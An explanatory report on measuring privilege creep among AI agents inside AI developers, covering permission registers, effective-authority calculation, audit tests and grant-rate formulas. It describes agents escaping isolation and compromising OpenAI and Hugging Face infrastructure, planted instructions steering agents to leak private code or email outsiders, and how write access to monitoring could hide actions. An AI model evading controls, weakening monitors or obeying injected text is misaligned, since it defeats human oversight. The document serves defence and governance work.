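# Measuring privilege creep in AI agents' access to training and monitoring systems

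## AI agents' permissions inside an AI developer, and how they accumulate

Privilege creep is the build-up of permissions beyond what current work requires. It happens wherever people grant access to computer systems more readily than they remove it, and security staff have long dealt with it among human employees and the automated accounts that run software. It can also happen to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as writing code, launching experiments or searching logs, using tools connected to it. AI developers now run large numbers of these agents on the systems they use to build and supervise their own models.

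In a hypothetical case, a team training a language model sets up an agent to read the training logs and report anything odd. The agent is good at spotting runs that crashed for trivial reasons, so an engineer lets it restart them. Many of the restarted runs fail again because of a wrong setting, so a month later the engineer lets the agent edit the run configuration, the file that specifies which code, data and settings a training run uses. When the project ends, nobody withdraws these permissions, and the agent can still read logs, restart runs and edit configurations on a computer cluster that other teams have since taken over.

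### Permissions, grants and credentials

A permission is an authorised operation on a resource, such as reading the training logs or restarting a failed run. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, write each permission as a pair of operation and resource, which makes permissions easy to count. A grant is the decision that gives an agent one or more permissions, with a start date and sometimes an end date. The team in the example made three grants, none with an end date. A credential is the token, key or certificate that lets its holder use the granted permissions. The difference between a grant and a credential matters when someone tries to revoke access, because deleting a grant may achieve little while a token issued under it still works.

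Developers usually define an agent role, which is a named configuration, and start many short-lived instances from it, all with the same permissions. In the example, "log watcher" would be the role, and the copy someone started at nine on Tuesday would be an instance.

Effective authority is everything an agent can cause to happen at a given moment, directly or through the credentials, tools and other agents within its reach. It is often broader than the agent's list of permissions suggests. Suppose a configuration file names the program that a training run executes. An agent that can both edit the file and restart the run can execute a program of its choice with the run's own access, which may include the training data and the saved model weights. Neither permission alone would allow this. Microsoft warns in its security guidance for agents that an agent's connections to email, files, a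 ticketing system and a code repository may each look low-risk, but together allow actions that nobody authorised as a whole.

The standard for judging these permissions is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975: every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so the principle applies to an agent whether or not anyone suspects it of pursuing its own aims. By this standard, an agent's excess is the permissions it holds that its current work doesn't need. The excess can grow when the work changes, even if nobody grants new permissions, as it did when the project in the example ended and the log watcher's excess went from zero to three.

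Organisations rarely meet the standard. Parkinson and colleagues cite a count of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, of which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. They expect the standard to be even harder to meet for general-purpose agents, whose needs change from task to task and sometimes in the middle of one. A fixed set of permissions wide enough for every task will therefore usually be too wide for the task at hand.

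### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can act under an identity of its own, or it can borrow the identity of the person who started it.

Letting an agent borrow a user's credentials is convenient, but it can give the agent far more access than its task requires. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub. If the user signs in with an older, broad access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. It needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues in one repository. Attackers can exploit the extra access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of malicious text in a public repository that steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. Inside an AI developer, a senior researcher may have accumulated access over several years and projects, and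 every agent that runs with that researcher's credentials gets all of it.

An agent with its own identity has only the permissions someone has granted it, and an investigator can tell its actions from a person's. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named human owner and a written purpose. It also describes teams that cannot tell whether an agent is acting under its own identity, a user's, or a mix of the two. After an incident, their logs may show which tool the agent called but not who authorised the action or under what role.

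The choice also affects measurement, because a count of grants made to agents would miss borrowed authority. An agent that runs under a researcher's name may have no grants of its own but still have very wide effective authority, which grows whenever the researcher's does.

### Why grants accumulate

The engineer with the failing restarts can solve the problem that afternoon by letting the agent edit the configuration, and so benefits directly from making the grant. A narrower grant, for certain settings on certain runs until the end of the month, would take longer to design without helping the engineer any more. Microsoft describes much the same sequence. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. When the work expands to fixing what the agent finds, the team grants wider access than it intended rather than redesign the role, and moves on.

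From then on, nothing draws attention to the grant. An unused permission raises no error, adds nothing to a bill, and doesn't appear in activity logs, which record only what agents did. According to Parkinson and colleagues, excess authority persists because its holders never use most of it. The grant still puts the whole organisation at risk of harm at some unknown later date.

Anyone who considers removing the permission has an incentive to leave it in place. They cannot be sure what depends on it, because a job that runs only once a quarter may need it. They would be blamed the same day if something broke, but nobody would notice a removal that caused no problems.

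When the agent's owner, who knew why it could edit configurations, moves to another team, the new owner inherits a list of permissions without the reasons for them. Leaving the list alone is then the safe choice. Microsoft names two habits that make the problem worse. Teams grant administrator roles to get a pilot working and never narrow them, and they give "temporary" access with no expiry mechanism, which in practice becomes permanent.

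Microsoft sells identity software and describes these patterns as typical without giving counts, so its account is evidence of how creep happens but not of how common it is. The mechanism is plausible because each step makes sense for the person taking it, so creep can happen without anyone being careless.

### What changes when the holder is an agent

Most of that mechanism carries over from human employees, because people still grant the permissions and hesitate to remove them. Some of the remedies carry over less well. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed making the hidden risk of access visible by pricing each access to a secret document in risk tokens. Later schemes, which Parkinson and colleagues review, gave employees a budget to spend on permissions. One of the most developed relied on self-interest, since employees who spent their budget quickly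 could expect an earlier audit. As Parkinson and colleagues point out, an agent does not fear an audit. A system outside the agent therefore has to enforce the limit by refusing the request.

Agents also lack the event that most often prompts a clean-up of permissions. When an employee leaves or changes jobs, many companies use the change in the personnel record to close accounts. An agent instance may run for twenty minutes, but ending it removes no permissions, because they belong to the role and the next instance starts with the same set.

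A careless grant of permissions to an AI agent's role widens what every copy in that role can do at once, whereas the same grant to an employee affects only one person. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect automated researchers to run in parallel, around the clock and much faster than people, for as long as computing power is available. Agents also seem too ready to use privileges they don't need. In a test of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases where a less privileged one would have been enough.

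Privilege creep should be easier to measure and reverse among AI agents than among people, provided that someone sets out to do it. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems produce extensive logs and intermediate outputs, and that a company can monitor an agent continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with staff. A developer can also give each new instance only the access its task needs and withdraw that access afterwards. This arrangement, known as just-in-time access, would exhaust a human workforce with requests.

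### How much work agents do at AI developers

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a real incident similar to the invented case. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. While the crashes were continuing, an engineer gave Claude a little text for context and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would usually take two to three days. It does not report what happened to Claude's access afterward.

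The same publication reports that Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase was more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's news report on those figures, *AI's role in building AI surging?*, says Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. On a scale by the research group Epoch AI, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises. Anthropic reported no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

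OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. That is nearly 25 agent-hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. Before June, agents' total working time had been below that of humans. OpenAI also found notable growth in the use of agents to monitor runs, which was the log watcher's first task. Agents still needed a good deal of steering. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

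| Developer | Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | over 80% | May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% | August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Agents at work at once on the most-used internal platform | about 30,000 | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Agent-workdays per human workday in research | 3.1 | mid-August 2026 |

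The companies reported all these figures themselves and chose what to count. OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary and notes that its usage data cover most but not all of its agents' work. Outside checks have begun but are limited. The evaluation organisation METR had a high degree of access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

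These are measures of work, and they don't show how much access the work involves. Thirty thousand agents might share a dozen narrow roles or several hundred broad ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists what the two companies report. The list includes productivity, experiment speed and how often people step in, but not a count of agents' permissions. Chan and colleagues have proposed that companies keep such a count in the form of AI permission lists.

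### Training systems and monitoring systems

Which systems an agent's surplus permissions cover matters as much as how many it has. Training systems are the code, data, compute schedulers and model weights that a developer uses to build and change models. Monitoring systems are the logs, detectors, evaluation tools, approval rules and access rules that people use to watch and limit agents.

Anthropic's September figures give an idea of how much the company relies on monitoring. Mint reports that every agent action on the company's systems passes through an online monitor before it takes effect. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in the month. Another monitor analyses activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases a week reach a human.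 Apart from the staff who direct particular agents, then, people see almost none of this activity unless software selects it for them.

An agent with write access to training code can ruin a run or make unwanted changes to a model. The damage may be serious, but logs, evaluations and detectors can still reveal it, and people can still halt the run. An agent with write access to the monitoring systems can remove those safeguards. It could raise a detector's threshold so that some of the 50 cases never reach anyone, delete log entries, or exempt a class of actions from approval. It could do so without intending any harm. For example, an agent asked to cut down on noisy alerts could reasonably interpret that as an instruction to raise the threshold, and the staff who rely on the alerts would notice only that there were fewer of them.

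Some files affect both training and monitoring. The run configuration in the opening example belongs to the training side, but such a file may also set how much a run records and where the records go. If it does, permission to edit the file is also write access to monitoring, even if the permission is listed only as training access. Read access to monitoring carries a smaller risk, since an agent that can read a detector's rules can learn what the detector misses.

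### Formal and effective control

People have formal control when they have the right to decide, and effective control when they can see what is happening, change it and stop it. In its September account, OpenAI says that people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, which are all forms of formal control. An organisation can keep all of these rights while becoming less able to see, change or stop what is happening.

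Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction in their definition of oversight, which requires both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They add that people who are able to oversee the process may still not do so, because of cost or neglect. This can easily happen when people are asked to approve an agent's actions. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. A record full of human approvals is therefore weak evidence of human judgement, although the figure does not prove inattention, since many of those requests may have deserved approval.

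Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, code output had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. They acknowledge that open-source projects differ from the inside of an AI company, and the number of comments is a rough measure of reviewers' attention.

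Their claim is also too strong for one part of control, because a person can stop a system without understanding it. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service that supplied isolated environments for running code in training. It later restored the service with significant additional restrictions. OpenAI didn't need to have read the agents' code to decide on the shutdown, but somebody had to notice the compromise and the shutdown mechanism had to still work.

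Permissions affect each of these abilities separately. In the opening example, the project lead may keep the formal right to approve every configuration change. But whether the lead sees a change depends on who can write to the log that records it, and whether the lead can reverse it depends on who else can edit the file. Stopping the agent depends on whether revoking its access also disables the credentials already in circulation. Microsoft advises teams to rehearse this last step by disabling an agent's identity, replacing its credentials and undoing its changes.

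## Recording which systems agents can reach and checking the record

A developer can't tell whether its agents' permissions are building up unless it keeps a record of them, and many organisations don't. Borah (2026), in *Governing AI Agent Identities*, gives the example of a customer support agent whose credential dates from a two-week pilot. The agent does one kind of lookup, but its credential can read the entire customer table. According to Borah, most organisations would need days to work out what such a credential could reach, because nobody wrote it down. Borah works for a company that sells security products for agents and gives no figures for this claim.

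The record, called the register from here on, can be an ordinary database. To build it, a developer lists its agent roles and their owners, lists the actions that matter most, decides how much human approval each action needs, and stores every grant as a dated event. A hypothetical developer has 40 agent roles, including the log watcher from the opening example, and 1,000 active grants, each covering one permission.

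### Roles and owners

The register should list roles rather than instances, because permissions belong to the role. Each entry gives the role's name, human owner and written purpose. It also shows whether the role acts under its own identity or a user's, who can start it, and which other agents it can start.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other government cyber security agencies, recommends keeping a registry of this kind and denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in it. This rule gives engineers a reason to register their agents, since an unregistered agent won't work. Without it, they gain nothing from registering, and the registry depends on their goodwill.

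Borah advises naming the owner when the role is created, and justifying the role's permissions by its stated purpose instead of copying them from an earlier agent. The purpose has to be specific enough to rule permissions out. A reviewer can see that permission to edit configurations doesn't fit if the log watcher's purpose is "read training logs and report anomalies", but almost any permission would fit "support the training team".

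### Actions that matter and the approval they need

An AI developer's systems allow thousands of operations, most of which barely affect human control. A short list of important actions is easier to maintain than a full one. The invented developer lists six actions, three on training systems and three on monitoring systems, and sets a level of human approval for each.

| Action | Systems | Human approval required | Roles permitted |
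|---|---|---|---|
| Change production code | Training | One reviewer before the change takes effect | 12 |
| Start a training run | Training | None for small runs, one person for large ones | 9 |
| Read model weights | Training | One person beforehand | 4 |
| Edit a detector | Monitoring | Two people beforehand | 2 |
| Delete logs | Monitoring | Forbidden to agents | 0 |
| Change access rules | Monitoring | Forbidden to agents | 0 |

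Some developers will also use agents to approve actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a human approver when the stakes are high. The register should list agents' approvals separately from human ones so that nobody counts them as human review.

A table like this resembles the AI permission list, the last of 14 metrics proposed by Chan and colleagues. They ask each company to list the actions its AI systems are authorised to take, with the default level of human review for each and any notable exceptions. Their examples are modifying production code, starting training runs, deploying models and accessing sensitive systems or data. They expect the list to show how far a company has automated its research and how much oversight it needs, since significant actions without human review call for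 more oversight.

Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high and count it among the most feasible starting points for companies that want to track how automation affects oversight. A company that uses agents for research must already decide what to let them do, so it only has to record those decisions systematically. This means defining the actions, collecting the permissions from each team and keeping the list current.

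They also name three limitations. The first is that formal permissions may differ from actual practice, because staff may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without much thought. If the register stores each exception as a grant, people can count the exceptions but can't tell from the register which approvals were careless.

Defining the actions is also difficult, because they have to be specific enough to be informative but general enough to compare between companies with different infrastructure. A developer can store permissions in detail, down to the individual repository or log, and assign each to one of a few broad actions for comparison. It then has to keep those assignments stable, or recategorizing a permission will look like a change in access.

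Chan and colleagues also point out that the list doesn't account for how reliable an agent is. A company might need less oversight of an agent that makes far fewer mistakes than a person, even if the agent can take high-stakes actions. This omission matters if the list is meant to show how much danger a company faces, but it matters less for measuring privilege creep, because a permission the work doesn't need is surplus however reliable the agent is. An agent that is reliable in ordinary work may also still fail when an attacker plants instructions in the text it reads.

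A permission list describes policy at one moment. It can show that agents may change production code after review, but not how many roles gained that permission this quarter, who approved it or when it ends. Tracking those details requires a record of each grant.

### Grants as dated events

Many access systems store only current permissions, so changing a permission erases its old value. The register should record each grant in an entry that nobody overwrites, with its date, requester, approver, reason, scope and end date. It should record removals, extensions and refused requests as separate entries.

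A list of current permissions would show only that the log watcher can edit run configurations. The record of the grant would show that an engineer requested this permission on 4 March because restarted runs were failing on a wrong setting, that the team lead approved it for one cluster, and that nobody set an end date. A new owner of the role can then see that the reason no longer applies. An analyst can also reconstruct which permissions every role held on any past day by listing the grants that had begun by then and had neither expired nor been removed.

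A system that issues temporary access may approve requests automatically under a policy. The register should then name the policy and the person responsible for it. Access can also widen without a new grant. If a role can write to "all repositories in the training group", it gains access whenever someone adds a repository to the group, so the register should also record changes to the group.

Agents may also pass permissions to other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They would allow agents to delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants. An investigator can use that chain to trace a sub-agent's access back to the person who first allowed it.

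The register is itself a monitoring system, and an agent that could edit it could hide a grant or invent an approval. Parkinson and colleagues' design relies on an append-only log of grants and calls.

### Ranking permissions by power

A plain count of permissions gives equal weight to reading a help page and administering a cluster. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weighting each permission by what its type of operation can change, with 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or deciding who may do what. Computing platforms already provide much of this ordering. GitHub ranks its repository roles from Read through Triage, Write and Maintain to Admin, and Amazon's cloud service sorts every action into one of five access levels.

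Suppose the invented developer's 1,000 grants consist of 700 to read, 250 to write and 50 to administer. Their total power is 700 × 1 + 250 × 3 + 50 × 9 = 1,900. The administrative grants are 5% of the count but 24% of the power. If the developer replaced 50 read grants with administrative ones, the count would stay at 1,000 and the power would rise by 400.

The weights are illustrative. Parkinson and colleagues describe the resulting score as a way of ordering alternatives and measuring exposure, not as a probability of compromise or an estimate of loss. The score depends heavily on the weights. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, the administrative grants would account for 14% of the developer's total power, and with weights of 1, 10 and 100 they would account for 61%. A developer should therefore fix its weights before looking at the trend, and check whether the trend holds with a different set.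 A total of 1,900 means little by itself, and it isn't comparable with another company's total unless both define their permissions in the same way.

### Flags for combinations and monitoring access

Adding up permission weights misses some dangers. Parkinson and colleagues deliberately leave confidentiality out of the power score, so permission to read secret model weights scores 1, the same as permission to read a public web page. They handle confidentiality with a separate rule, adapted from Meta's "Agents Rule of Two". An agent shouldn't have all three of these in one session: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something.

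A role that can read public web pages, read model weights and upload files to an outside server scores 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, lower than a role that can read ten internal manuals. But an attacker who puts instructions on a web page might get an agent with the first role to publish the weights. Removing any one of the role's three permissions would prevent this attack.

Removing a permission afterwards isn't always enough, because sensitive data an agent has already read remain in the text it is working from. Parkinson and colleagues therefore check everything the agent has had access to since its session began. If an agent reads private files, gives up that access and then asks for an outside channel, it still counts as having both.

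Their cost formula also provides a warning before an agent holds the full forbidden combination. It multiplies the cost of the agent's extra permissions by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the combination the agent already holds. The multiplier is 1.5 for an agent with one of the three properties and 3 for an agent with two. A request for the last property is refused regardless of how much the agent could pay. The equivalent for a register is a count of the roles one grant away from a forbidden combination.

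A developer can add combinations of permissions specific to its own systems, such as editing a run configuration and restarting the run, or writing a code change and approving it. A role that can change access rules needs a flag even if it has no other permissions, because an agent with that role could give itself the rest.

Write access to monitoring systems also needs its own flag. Deleting a security log and editing a scratch file are both writes with a weight of 3, but deleting the log can hide other actions. Of the hypothetical developer's 1,000 grants, 30 allow changes to monitoring systems, mostly to evaluation tools and log settings. Doubling the number of these grants could add as little as 90 points to the total, an increase of less than 5%, so the developer tracks them separately.

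The flag has to depend on what a permission allows, not just its name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. A register that listed its permission as "install patches" would not have shown that the agent could delete logs. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs.

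### Calculating effective authority

The patching agent could at least use its permission directly. Often an agent's access runs through something else, and the register's entries are then only the starting point. To calculate effective authority, which includes this indirect reach, an analyst begins with the permissions listed for a role and adds whatever those permissions make available. The analyst then repeats the process on the enlarged set until a pass adds nothing new. Each pass has to cover the following:

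- Group membership. Add the permissions of every group the role belongs to, and of any larger groups that contain those groups.
- Inherited user rights. If the role runs with a user's credentials, add everything the user can do. When several people can start the role, calculate the result for each of them.
- Shared credentials. Add everything allowed by each credential the role can read or use, including keys left in configuration files.
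- Tool servers. These programs carry out an agent's tool calls, often with credentials of their own. Parkinson and colleagues assume that a server can exercise the full scope of any credential it holds, so a cautious analyst adds that full scope even if the tools on offer are narrower.
- Sub-agents. Add the permissions of every agent that the role can start or instruct.

The analyst also applies the rules about combinations. The log watcher's permission to read logs has a weight of 1, and its permissions to restart runs and edit configurations have weights of 3 each, so its recorded power is 7. On the first pass, being able to edit configurations and restart runs gives it the run's own access, which covers reading the training data and reading and writing the saved model weights. On the second pass, the analyst finds that the run shares a storage key with the evaluation team, and that the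 key allows writing to the evaluation results. A third pass adds no further access.

The log watcher role has gone from three permissions to seven, and its power from 7 to 15, without anyone having to grant it another permission. It can read model weights, although the developer meant to allow only four other roles to do so, and it can alter evaluation results, which are part of monitoring.

Some of this reach is less certain than the rest. A role with a working key can use it, but a role that can message another agent may or may not get that agent to act. Security specialists call the second case a "confused deputy", in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners gives the example of a procurement agent that other agents have come to trust. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the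 agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity carried out the actions. An analyst should keep two totals, one for reach that follows directly from permissions and credentials and one that also includes what other agents might do on request.

The calculation is most useful when run in reverse, starting from a particular action and finding every role that can bring it about. A finding such as "Eleven roles can change a detector, and we approved two" is easier to act on than a list of forty scores. Working in this direction also avoids double counting, which would inflate a company-wide total when many roles share one key.

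An agent's effective authority needs recalculating on a schedule as well as after each grant, because it can grow even when the agent is granted nothing new. A researcher whose credentials the agent borrows may join a new project, or someone may install a more powerful key on a tool server the agent uses. Storing each result with its date makes these increases visible.

### A broad GitHub token

The GitHub assistant in Parkinson and colleagues' paper holds its user's broad token and has roughly 40 tools available, 16 of which can write. Summarising one repository's issues takes only two of the 40, or about 5%, and neither can write.

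Counting tools understates the surplus access, because the token works in every repository the user can access. In a worked example from Parkinson and colleagues, the user can access 50 repositories, 48 of them private. If every tool worked in every repository, the assistant would have 40 × 50 = 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, 800 of which would allow writing, but it needs only two. If the 24 read-only tools each have a weight of 1 and the other 16 each have a weight of 3, the assistant's power is 72 in each repository and 3,600 overall, compared with the 2 that the task requires.

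These figures are rough because some tools don't act on a repository. They also depend on what is counted. Parkinson and colleagues score whole classes of operation, such as reading or writing one repository's contents. Under their method, read and write access to 50 repositories scores 50 × (1 + 3) = 200, excluding administrative rights, while the access the task needs scores 1. Both methods show a very large surplus, but switching between them could lower a developer's total by more than 90% even if it removed no access.

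The surplus can come from default settings. According to GitHub's documentation, its tool server loads a default collection of tools when the user doesn't specify one. Users can instead pick individual tools or turn on a read-only mode. GitHub (2025) found that loading only 3 to 10 of the most used tools reduced the space that tools take up in the model's context window, the text it can consider at once, by about 60–90% compared with the defaults. The person granting access therefore benefits immediately from keeping it narrow, which is rare.

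Giving an assistant fewer tools doesn't narrow the access its token grants. The assistant keeps the wider access if it can read the token from a settings file or if another tool server uses the same token. The register therefore needs separate entries for the tools and the credential behind them. Parkinson and colleagues note that a token restricted to reading the one repository would have prevented the attack they describe, in which planted text led an agent to publish private code. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, so people are tempted to issue a broad token at the start.

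### Checking the record against reality

Everything so far relies on information that people have entered or an analyst has found, and either can be incomplete. Parkinson and colleagues say their scheme's most demanding assumption is that every route by which an agent can act passes through the system that issues its credentials. That system can measure only the authority it has issued, so it misses any authority added by keys inside tools, tokens that tool servers have kept, and confused deputies.

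The simplest check is to compare the register with the identities that exist, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend doing periodically. The developer lists the accounts, keys and tokens for its clusters, code repositories and cloud services, and matches them to registered roles. An account with no entry may belong to a forgotten pilot, and an entry with no account may mean that a role has ended or now runs under someone else's identity. Borah warns that a high matching rate can be misleading, because an inventory that covers 94% of agent identities does not show what those identities can reach.

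The next check compares the register with activity logs. Each logged action should match a permission that the role held at that time. An action without a match means either that the register is missing an entry or that nobody approved the access. This check requires detailed logs. Microsoft recommends recording the agent's identity, the role and scope it used, the resource, the action, the time and any user on whose behalf it acted, along with an identifier that links the original request to each later step. A log of the model's written replies is not enough, because it omits the tool calls and access decisions.

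Logs don't show unused permissions or routes that no agent has taken. They may also miss some actions, because a tool can operate outside the area that the developer monitors. Logs that an agent can edit are weak evidence about that agent.

A developer can look for access that has left no record by testing whether its systems block the actions they should. A script signs in with a role's real credentials and attempts something the role shouldn't be able to do, using a harmless target such as a dummy log or an empty repository. The test uses a script because a language model might decline to try, and its refusal wouldn't show whether it had permission.

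The hypothetical developer has 40 roles and six important actions, so it can test all 240 role-action pairs every night. Its table permits 27 of them, so the other 213 attempts should fail. Any that succeeds reveals either a gap in the register or a faulty control. There are far more ordinary operations, so the developer can test a random sample of those instead. If 300 randomly chosen requests that should fail all do fail, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such requests would succeed.

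These tests should include access that the developer has just withdrawn. Some systems check permissions only at start-up and keep relying on that decision. Parkinson and colleagues also point out that revocation takes time to spread, that systems may hold copies of tokens, and that requests already under way will finish. Testing one minute after a removal and again an hour later would show how long the old access lasts.

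Direct attempts still miss indirect routes. If a script used the log watcher's credentials to request the model weights, the storage system would refuse, and the role would pass the test even though it can reach the weights through a training run. The developer therefore also has to test the routes found when calculating effective authority, using a dummy run and dummy weights.

Agents may also gain access that no such calculation predicted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 in which the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody had granted them this access, so even a complete list of grants would not have included it.

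A mismatch between the register and the logs is useful only if someone has the job of investigating it and the authority to suspend the role in the meantime. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

OpenAI has since said it is investing in automated tests that use its own models to continuously probe the boundaries around its workloads and networks. Such tests can find routes that nobody thought to include in a script. The developer should enter each of these routes in the register with the date it was found and the earliest date it could have been used, and leave the approver field blank. The developer can then count this access separately from access that somebody chose to give.

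## Measuring how fast grants are added and removed

A developer with a register of dated grants can calculate how quickly its agents gain and lose access. It needs both rates, because access builds up if staff make 50 grants a quarter and never remove any, but not if they make 300 and remove 300 old ones.

Two systems can grant access at the same rate but leave agents with very different numbers of usable permissions. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replayed 12 simulated workflows of four to seven steps, in which each step needed one new permission. Under one policy, the agent received each permission when it first needed it and kept it, while under another, the permission expired at the end of the step. Both policies made the same grants, an average of 5.5 per workflow, but at the end all of them were still usable under the first policy and none were under the second.

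Yu and colleagues then had a small language model, Qwen2 7B, run one simulated email workflow. After the agent sent an approved message, it encountered a planted instruction to send a second one to an outsider. The second message went out in all nine runs under three policies that let the agent keep its permissions, and in none of the three runs where its permissions expired. The expiring policy relied on perfect knowledge of what each step required, which no real system has, so these results provide little evidence of how well expiry would work in practice.

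### Formulas

Let A be the number of grants added in a period and R the number removed. G₀ is the number of active grants at the start and G₁ the number at the end.

- Grant velocity = A ÷ length of the period
- Weighted grant velocity = (read grants added × 1 + write grants added × 3 + administrative grants added × 9) ÷ length of the period
- Revocation ratio = R ÷ A
- Net growth = A − R, or (A − R) ÷ G₀ as a share of the starting total

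The number of grants at the end of a period equals the number at the start plus those added minus those removed (G₁ = G₀ + A − R). This holds only if removals include every way a grant can end, such as expiry, revocation by a person or the retirement of a role.

The identity can also be used to check the register. Suppose the additions and removals imply 1,270 active grants, but the access systems contain 1,290. Then either someone made 20 grants without recording them, or 20 recorded removals never took effect.

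Net growth also equals A × (1 − revocation ratio), so the total rises when the ratio is below 1 and stays level when it is 1. A developer that already has surplus access needs a ratio above 1 for a while, because a ratio of 1 keeps the surplus the same size.

### Two quarters at the hypothetical developer

The hypothetical developer begins quarter 1 with 40 agent roles and 1,000 active grants. In quarter 2 it sets up ten more roles.

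| Measure | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles at the end | 40 | 50 | +25% |
| Grants added | 300 | 420 | +40% |
| Read, write and administrative grants added | 240, 54, 6 | 300, 96, 24 | |
| Weighted additions | 456 | 804 | +76% |
| Grants removed | 240 | 210 | −12.5% |
| Revocation ratio | 0.80 | 0.50 | |
| Net growth | 60 (6%) | 210 (20%) | |
| Grants at the end | 1,060 | 1,270 | +20% |
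| Grants per role at the end | 26.5 | 25.4 | −4% |

The weighted additions are 240 × 1 + 54 × 3 + 6 × 9 = 456 in quarter 1 and 300 × 1 + 96 × 3 + 24 × 9 = 804 in quarter 2. They rise faster than the raw count because the grants added in quarter 2 are more powerful on average. The 18 extra administrative grants account for 162 points, nearly half of the 348-point rise. Changing the weights affects the size of the rise but not its direction. Weights of 1, 2 and 4 give a rise of 58%, and weights of 1, 10 and 100 give 165%.

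The revocation ratio falls mainly because staff add grants faster. If they had removed 240 grants again in quarter 2, the ratio would still have dropped to 0.57. A growing developer can expect some decline, since a grant made in June for a project that runs until December isn't due for removal yet. Analysts can allow for this delay by dividing removals by the previous quarter's additions. The ratio for quarter 2 is then 210 ÷ 300 = 0.70, which is still a decline from 0.80 if additions were also about 300 in the quarter before the example begins.

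The ratio can also be misleadingly high when staff remove only the least powerful grants. If all 210 removals in quarter 2 were read grants, their combined weight would be 210, against 804 for the additions, and the weighted revocation ratio would be only 0.26.

Temporary access distorts the ratio in the same direction. Suppose the developer also issues 5,000 one-hour grants in quarter 2, and all of them expire on time. It would then have 5,420 additions and 5,210 removals, a ratio of 0.96, but the total would still grow by 210. Temporary grants therefore need a separate count.

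The number of grants would double in a little under a year at quarter 2's growth rate, but in about three years at quarter 1's. Two quarters are too few to choose between these projections, but the difference is a good reason to calculate the figures for a third quarter.

### Choosing a denominator

Grants per role is the only measure in the table that seems to show access shrinking. It falls because the developer has more roles, and new roles tend to start with few grants. If the ten new roles have 12 grants each, or 120 in total, the 40 older roles have the other 1,150, and their average has risen from 26.5 to 28.75. Reporting old and new roles separately would show this rise.

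An average over thousands of accounts can also hide a single dangerous role. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) describes a breach at Microsoft that began with an old test account outside the company's production systems. The account had accumulated elevated privileges, which the attacker used to create malicious applications. The developer should therefore also list by name the roles with the broadest access.

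Dividing new grants by the number of instances is worse than dividing them by the number of roles. Suppose the hypothetical developer's roles start 20,000 instances in quarter 1 and 60,000 in quarter 2. New grants per 1,000 instances fall from 15 to 7, only because agents run more often.

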